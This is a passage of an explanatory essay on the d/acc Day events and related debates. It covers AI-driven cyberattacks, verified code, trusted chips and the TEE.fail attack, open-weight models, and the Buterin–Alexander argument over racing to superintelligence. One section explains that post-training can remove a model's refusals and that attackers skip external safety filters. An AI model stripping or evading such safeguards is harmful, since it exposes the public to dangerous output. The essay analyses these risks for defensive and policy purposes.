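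Buterin was more worried about a small group, or eventually a group of machines, holding so much power that nobody could escape it. He cited facial recognition, which has made protest much riskier in authoritarian countries. He didn't want to halt progress, because he thought stagnation brings more social conflict. As in his first essay, he preferred tools that work closely with people, and he doubted that creating independent artificial life was necessary or even desirable.

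Benet and Buterin both feared that a leaked AI model could end the world and that whoever controlled the model could rule permanently. They differed mostly in which they feared more. Opening the model would be an irreversible mistake if a leak could end the world, but closing it off would make things worse if permanent rule were the likelier disaster. Buterin's preference for tools that keep humans involved avoids this choice only until competition pushes the humans out, which he had already conceded might happen.

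Song approached the problem from computer security. She wanted AI agents to serve their users rather than the revenue of the companies that train them. She said her group's analysis showed AI helping attackers more than defenders in the near term. To counter this, she proposed using AI to write software together with a proof that it is secure. This is perhaps the most practical of the three proposals because it would be useful whether AI ends up open or closed.

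### How the forecast held up

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), published the following month, gives three grounds for judging whether attackers or defenders gain more. The first is that many defensive abilities are also useful for attack. A program that finds flaws in its user's software also finds them in other people's, and one that writes repairs can write malware. The second is that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. The third is economic.

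By late 2026 there was evidence that attackers were gaining. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using agent software designed for authorised security testing, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This is what we would expect from Song's reasoning, and it also supports Benet's worry about open models. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses was new, but attackers could now exploit organisations that neglect basic security faster, more cheaply and more persistently.

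A week later, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, even though the testers had planted no flaw for them to find.

Defenders were also making gains. Earlier in November, the NCSC's chief executive said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched over a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

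The best evidence for defence comes from Project Glasswing. In this project, the AI company Anthropic gave some large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compares these firms with Chinese and Russian ones that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

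That last figure overstates the improvement, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. If attackers exploit six flaws out of 100 and later six out of 300, the share falls by two thirds. Still, attackers did not take advantage of the extra disclosures, as many had seriously worried they would, and the firms closed many holes before anyone used them.

So Song was right about organisations that are slow to install security fixes, but too pessimistic about big software companies. This is awkward for d/acc because the clearest gain for defence came from one company choosing who could use a powerful model, while some attackers relied on models that anyone can download. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* also warns that restricted access makes software security unequal between countries.

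### Code that comes with a proof

Song's remedy would change the balance more permanently. Programmers normally test software on examples, which can miss an input that an attacker finds. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes the alternative as producing a program together with a specification of what it should do for every valid input and a proof that it does so.

One of its examples is a program that looks for a value $x$ in a list $a$ of $n$ items. Suppose it returns a position $r$, or −1 if $x$ isn't there. A specification could then be

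$$(0 \le r < n \text{ and } a[r] = x) \;\text{ or }\; (r = -1 \text{ and } a[i] \ne x \text{ for every } i).$$

The program goes through the list from the start and stops if it finds $x$. The proof relies on the fact that no item the program has passed equals $x$. This is true at the start, when the program has passed nothing, and it stays true because the program moves on only when the current item isn't $x$. If the program reaches the end, it has passed every item, so returning −1 is correct. A separate checker verifies each step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

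People do have to trust the specification. If the AI leaves out the condition that $x$ must be absent when the answer is −1, a useless program that always returns −1 satisfies the specification. *CLEVER* (2025), a set of test problems for AI models, guards against this by requiring a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a hidden one written in advance.

That was hard for the models of the time. In *VERINA* (2025), another such benchmark, AI provers could confirm fewer than 4% of machine-written specifications, although ordinary testing accepted over 40%. The field has moved quickly since. *P³* (August 2026) takes its problems from real software libraries on GitHub, whereas many earlier benchmarks used short exercises and classical algorithms. The model receives a formal specification and writes both the program and the proof, so deciding what the software should do remains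 a separate task.

Proofs also don't protect the old software that organisations run, and the attackers the NCSC described were breaking in through familiar weaknesses. So for some years Song's remedy will probably protect new and critical code much better than it protects the average company.

### Taipei, 31 March 2025

The Taipei event took place at Shih Chien University the day before the ETHTaipei conference opened, according to ETHTaipei (2025). The organisers' agenda, d/acc Day (2025), lists speakers and times but no titles, so the subjects can only be guessed from the speakers' work. Buterin is the only person on both this agenda and Berkeley's. The Taipei agenda has people who work on publishing, journalism, public participation and digital identity in place of Berkeley's vaccine and sensor developers and AI panellists.

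Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and by then its cyber ambassador-at-large, spoke straight after Buterin in a slot shared with Gisele Chou. Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, has practical reasons to care about information defence. Devcon's *Audrey Tang* credits Tang with helping to protect the 2024 elections from cyber interference. Buterin's January essay had also mentioned Taiwan, as a place experimenting with legal liability for false advertising.

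Annie Jieping Zhang, the founder of the writing platform Matters, had the next slot. She, Tang and Buterin had already discussed digital identity and Worldcoin together on a Taipei stage, in Chinese, while Tang was still minister, BlockTempo reported. That event was about "plurality", Tang's name for technology that helps people cooperate across their differences. d/acc Day in Taipei therefore drew on a community that already had its own name for much of this work.

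In a transcript from Taiwan's digital ministry, Mashbean Huang describes his work there on a digital identity wallet, which the ministry was building as public infrastructure. He also contributes to FAB DAO, a group that tries out blockchain technology for public purposes. The group had about thirty active contributors in 2025, according to its *DAO Experiments in Taiwan* (2025). That year Huang wrote a guide to how the internet's builders have pursued democracy and freedom. Its title translates roughly as "guide to a defensive transition".

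This community also knew the funding problem first-hand. The volunteers of g0v, Taiwan's best-known civic technology group, had held a hackathon every two months for ten years. They stopped in April 2024 because their funding ran out, as a speaker from a related group explained in Devcon's *Transforming Systems* (2024).

The afternoon in Taipei had a more mixed lineup, including Hsiao-Wei Wang, co-executive director of the Ethereum Foundation; Max Wu of the shared-document service HackMD; and the president of a makers' club in Chiang Mai. Openwater also returned, this time represented by Mark Watson, who runs its Taiwanese operation and its manufacturing.

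## Singapore, Buenos Aires and what followed, September 2025 to December 2026

The fourth event took place on 30 September 2025 at the ArtScience Museum in Singapore. The host, who goes by the name sudo, also gave one of the talks. The organisers' agenda, d/acc Day (2025), lists 22 talks over four hours. Twenty of them had ten minutes each, and there were no panels, so speakers had little chance to argue with each other.

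At least six speakers came from Singaporean organisations. Bing Wen represented CheckMate, a service to which people forward suspicious messages for volunteers to check. People can use it for rumours in family chat groups, where nobody can attach a public note as they can with Community Notes. Bjorn Low of Edible Garden City spoke about the company's work growing food in the city, which relates to Buterin's idea of resilience because Singapore imports over 90% of its food. Other local talks covered 3D-printed aids for disabled people and civic technology.

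### Open models in Singapore

Three talks were about AI models that anyone can download. Gabriel Chua of GovTech, the government's technology agency, spoke on "Open Source AI Safety". Chen Guang of Nous Research followed with "Post-Training Open Weight Humanistic LLMs". Brandon Ong of AI Singapore, a national research programme, presented SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages.

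A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Post-training then teaches it how to behave, using example conversations and rewards for good answers. Post-training costs far less than the first stage, so a small country can take a model released by Google or Meta and improve its Malay or Thai, as AI Singapore has done. Nous Research also post-trains released models, to make assistants that refuse fewer requests than mainstream ones. Somebody else can use the same method to remove a model's refusal to help with a biological weapon.

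GovTech's LionGuard software survives this because it is a separate filter. It checks text for harmful content, including text in Singlish, the local mix of English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Anyone who runs a chatbot can add the filter, whichever model the chatbot uses. This protects the public from harmful chatbot output, but an attacker who runs the model at home will leave the filter out. Open-source safety tools therefore help honest operators much more than they hinder dishonest ones, and Benet's worry in Berkeley about arming attackers still stands.

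### Why a secret chip needs a trusted maker

Buterin also spoke in Singapore about "Open Silicon", and sudo spoke about "Trustless TEEs". Seven weeks later, these two subjects filled most of the morning in Buenos Aires. That event took place on 19 November 2025 at La Rural, an exhibition centre, as part of Devconnect. The final agenda, d/acc Day (2025), has 28 items and again lists sudo as host.

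A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a chip designed to keep data and programs secret even from the machine's owner. Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records on a rented server. In a typical system, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives the chip a secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The server's owner loads the hospital's program into the protected part of the chip, which encrypts everything the program writes to memory.
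3. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with the secret key.
4. The hospital checks the signature, the certificate and the fingerprint, and sends the records only if all three are right.

The hospital never sees the chip, so its only evidence that a real one is at the other end is the manufacturer's certificate. A manufacturer that kept copies of the keys could make an ordinary computer pass the test, and so could a government that forced the manufacturer to certify a false key. The chip's design is usually secret too, so outsiders can't easily look for a back door.

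Three weeks before the Buenos Aires event, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that needed no help from the chip manufacturer and less than $1,000 of equipment. They put a probe between a server's processor and its memory. The Intel and AMD chips they tested always encrypted the same value at the same address in the same way, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work backwards to secret keys. In some cases these included the keys used to prove that the chip is genuine. Both companies consider physical attacks like this to be outside what their products protect against, so someone renting a server from a stranger can't rely on those products to prevent them.

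### How an open chip could help

Quintus Kilbourn of Flashbots, an Ethereum research company, presented the Trustless TEE Initiative. It aims for a TEE that people can verify themselves, without having to trust the manufacturer. The obvious first step is to publish the design so anyone can check it for flaws.

A published design does not prove that the factory followed it. Inspectors can pick chips at random, take them apart and photograph the circuits. If a fraction $f$ of the chips has a back door and the inspectors examine $k$ of them from a large batch, the chance that they miss every bad chip is about

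$$(1-f)^k.$$

If one chip in a hundred is bad and they examine 300, the chance of finding no bad chips is about 5%. Sampling therefore works well against a factory that tampers with many chips, but is nearly useless against one that tampers with a single chip meant for a particular customer. To detect that kind of tampering, owners need to inspect the chip they will use without destroying it. This is possible to a degree because silicon lets some infrared light through, but the picture is less sharp.

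To protect the secret key, a chip can generate it from tiny accidental differences in its own circuits, so the factory never has a copy. Someone still has to record which public keys belong to genuine chips, but several independent inspectors could do that together. The chip would also need sensors or better memory encryption to resist probes. These measures still require trust, but they spread it among people who can check each other, which is what d/acc is supposed to do. They would also make Buterin's "soft pause" easier to accept, because owners have good reason to distrust a chip they can't inspect that can switch off their machine.

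Even a perfect TEE can leak information, because encryption hides what a program reads from memory but not where it reads. If the hospital's program goes to the same address every time a certain patient comes in, the server's owner can count the visits. Afonso Tinoco of Oblivious Labs spoke about the usual solution, oblivious RAM. One common version stores the records in a branching tree and assigns each record to a random branch. To fetch a record, the program reads the whole branch from root to tip, then moves the record to a new random branch. The owner sees only a series of random branches. With a million records, a branch has about $\log_2(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 20$ levels, so every lookup takes at least twenty times as much reading, plus writing the branch back.

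In the afternoon Guy Zyskind of Fhenix covered fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it and does not depend on special chips. Someone must still decrypt the answer, and whoever holds the key could also decrypt the original data. In the "threshold" version, several parties hold pieces of the key and can decrypt only if enough of them cooperate. The user then has to trust that most of these parties won't conspire, and has to accept computations that are often thousands of times slower.

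The morning's panel was about combining such tools. In an earlier draft of the agenda, also from d/acc Day (2025), the organisers described it as "Tying together various TTEE technologies (and more)". They later renamed it "Privacy Toolkit: TEEs and Programmable Crypto". One natural combination keeps each piece of a threshold key in a different make of TEE, so that an attacker would have to break several kinds of chip.

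### AI without the name, and hardware in the open

None of the Buenos Aires talks had AI in the title, whereas AI had the longest block at Berkeley. But AI probably still came up. Nicola Greco of ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, gave a talk called "Scaling Trust", which is also the name of an ARIA programme on how AI agents could negotiate for the people they represent and check that the other side keeps its word. The talk's title in the draft agenda, "Collapsing The Cost of Security And Coordination", fits the programme too, since two strangers' agents need some way to verify each other before they can make a deal. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is one candidate.

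Late in the afternoon Buterin moderated a half-hour panel on the difficulties of building hardware in the open. The agenda doesn't name the panellists. The difficulties are well known. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but each new version of a chip or sensor costs money and takes weeks or months to arrive. Chip factories usually make customers sign confidentiality agreements about the manufacturing process, so designers who want to publish everything may not be allowed to. Competitors can also copy an open design without having paid to develop it.

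Efabless had tried to solve part of this by putting many people's open designs on a shared production run, but it ran out of money and closed in early 2025. Buterin paid another company, Varro, to open up its pathogen sensor, and Varro hopes to do better by manufacturing the sensor itself. The Buenos Aires programme included more attempts of this kind, among them Openwater's medical devices, an Android phone built around Ethereum, and an air monitor called uCritAir.

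During the rest of the afternoon, Rohan Dixit spoke about long COVID and Georgia Lagoudas of Brown University about clean air and the brain. Mashbean Huang, who had been on the Taipei programme, drew lessons from Taiwan for a "Fabian" approach to d/acc. The Fabians were British socialists who believed in gradual reform, so he was presumably arguing for patience. Other talks covered innovation in Bhutan, regenerative farming and, in Spanish, reducing food losses. It is hard to see how all of these relate to defence, though the organisers promised a "golden thread" linking seemingly unrelated topics.

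### Who came back, and who paid

Buterin is the only person on all five programmes. Openwater appears on all four 2025 programmes, represented by Mary Lou Jepsen in Berkeley, Mark Watson in Taipei, and Aaron Timm in both Singapore and Buenos Aires. Tom Cirrito of Varro spoke in Bangkok, Berkeley and Singapore.

Most of the other returning speakers fall into two groups. Benet, Baxter, Sankaran and Weisser were on the first two programmes and none of the later ones. Timm, sudo, Markus Haas and Nicola Ceornea of the phone company Freedom Factory, and a hardware developer listed as M Pang were on the programmes in both Singapore and Buenos Aires. Pang appears under three affiliations. Taipei had few speakers in common with the other events, and Huang is its main link to a later one.

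Buterin and a few companies remained part of the series while the other speakers changed. People who work on vaccines, Community Notes and decentralized AI gave way to people who build devices and secure computers. This shift probably reflects the organisers' contacts and the host cities more than a change of doctrine, because Buterin was still arguing for all of these fields. As a result, a vaccine developer and a chip designer who both spoke at a d/acc Day may never have met.

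The event pages for Singapore and Buenos Aires list no attendance figures or sponsors, and they describe no project as having started at an earlier event. Attendees in Buenos Aires needed a Devconnect ticket, so they had probably come mostly for Ethereum, as in Bangkok.

Julian Zawistowski of the Golem Foundation spoke there about Octant, a platform that helps provide the money for public goods that quadratic and deep funding are used to divide. The foundation set aside 100,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, and deposited it to help secure the network, which pays depositors a reward. At 3% a year, the deposit would earn 3,000 ether and remain intact. Octant's users help decide which projects get a share of the earnings. This income is steadier than donations, but its dollar value rises and falls with the price of ether.

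imToken, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, called the day the most notable item at Devconnect, ahead of any technical upgrade. This came in a promotional article, so it is weak evidence that the day succeeded, but the article does show existing Ethereum work being relabelled as d/acc, as Buterin had worried would happen. Its examples of d/acc are more computers running Ethereum, easier-to-use wallets and zero-knowledge proofs, all of which Ethereum's developers were already working on. It also calls blockchain one of the strongest defensive technologies ever invented. It never mentions clean air, and brings up vaccines only in an example of attack being easier than defence.

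### 2026: a salon and a missing day

The next Devcon, the eighth, ran from 3 to 6 November 2026 in Mumbai. Beforehand, the community group Invisible Garden and its partners planned a small discussion about turning d/acc into projects for India. According to Invisible Garden's *d/acc Salon*, 24 people had signed up. The venue, "NS 13th Floor", was probably at Network School, a residential community in Malaysia that Devcon lists among its partners.

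A companion discussion, Invisible Garden's *Cosmolocal Road to Ethereum's Devcon India*, drew ten people. "Cosmolocalism" means sharing designs globally while making things locally, which is close to what Varro and Openwater are trying to do. The hosts also wanted to avoid the common pattern of big international conferences leaving little behind in the host country. The same criticism could apply to d/acc Day, a series of one-day events on three continents.

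No d/acc Day is known to have taken place in 2026, at Devcon 8 or elsewhere, though one may have. Devcon (2026) lists 24 preparatory events for August, none with d/acc in its name, although workshops on privacy, digital democracy and prediction markets covered some of the same topics. According to Devcon's speaker guidelines, the conference accepted fewer talks than in Bangkok and offered discussion corners and "Community Hubs" as other ways to take part. The guidelines gave priority to censorship resistance, open source, privacy and security, which covers the digital half of d/acc but leaves out biology. Devcon's closing page features some familiar speakers from the Mumbai conference, including Buterin, Audrey Tang and Zac Williamson, who had presented the privacy company Aztec in Singapore.

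### Buterin and Scott Alexander on the AI race

Three weeks after Devcon 8, Buterin returned to d/acc's unsettled question of what to do if superintelligent AI arrives before the defences. He was answering "Against SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), a post by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger he has admired since his teens.

*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alexander's definition in full. Under that definition, AI companies that take the dangers seriously must stop even if their rivals won't, their employees should quit, and countries that take the dangers seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on their own. Alexander would prefer a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments. But he thinks this probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival would then lie in what he calls Plan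 C.

As Buterin (2026) summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, Plan C starts with the more careful companies racing to build a lead. When AI is about to become really dangerous, they pause together and use their lead to make one system safe. They release it just before the careless companies catch up.

Buterin finds Plan C hard to reconcile with either of two common views of AI. If AI will be about as important as the industrial revolution, a small group in one country shouldn't decide who gets to share in it. If it could destroy the world within three years, nobody should be building it at full speed. He also argues against Alexander using Alexander's own earlier writing, which praised debate as an "asymmetric weapon" that works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anybody. Buterin thinks racing for a lead belongs with violence, since any company can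 do it and nearly every company believes it is the good one. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his further argument that if several laboratories adopt Plan C, each will see the others' progress as a threat, and the plan will become the race it was meant to win.

Alexander replied that he does favour bargaining and accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but he denies that the better side should then give up. He wants countries to avoid war, for example, but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would also like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but wouldn't ask one to disarm alone.

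*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) offers different comparisons. Suppose drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia plans to overthrow it first, defeat the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace thinks a government that had stopped the cartels should arrest the militia too. This comparison fits Plan C poorly because it includes a government able to arrest both sides, and Plan C is for a world where nobody can. Another of Pace's examples avoids this problem by describing an employee whose company used to work on safety but starts building a doomsday device, because a rival is building one and its own staff are more careful. Unlike a victory by Ukraine's army, this company's success might kill everyone.

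Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company's superintelligence has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe and a careless company's has a 40% chance. If the careful company stays in the race and wins half the time, the overall risk is 30%. If it drops out, the risk is 40%, so leaving helps only if it slows the race or alarms governments enough to bring the risk below 30%. Alexander doubts that it would. Mowshowitz expects reasonable versions of SURA to help on balance, even with Plan C, though he is unsure. He thinks Alexander's strongest point is that a good outcome may well have to come without a global pause.

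This calculation leaves out Buterin's other fear, that the winner will rule permanently. That fear makes a careful company's victory look worse. The calculation also treats a company's withdrawal as one decision. Buterin describes SURA mainly as advice to individual employees, while Alexander's definition covers companies and whole countries, so they are partly arguing about different things.

Buterin's alternative is d/acc on a larger scale. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists public access to models, widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. He is sympathetic to open-weight labs in China and elsewhere because their models make other countries less dependent on a few American firms. He doubts that the leading labs' plans for sharing their wealth would give people abroad any enforceable claim to it.

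He also suggests a "transparent sandbox", in which several jurisdictions each hold part of an advanced model's weights, the numbers that training produces. In principle, each could run its own part and pass the results to the next, so no single organisation would have the whole model and any participant could halt it. This doesn't combine easily with open access, since splitting up a model achieves nothing if everyone can download it. But Buterin also promises to explain what he would do if he were more worried about superintelligence and open weights than he is, and the sandbox was probably his answer. Rival governments would still need to cooperate before any of them had the complete model, and Alexander argues for Plan C on the expectation that they won't.
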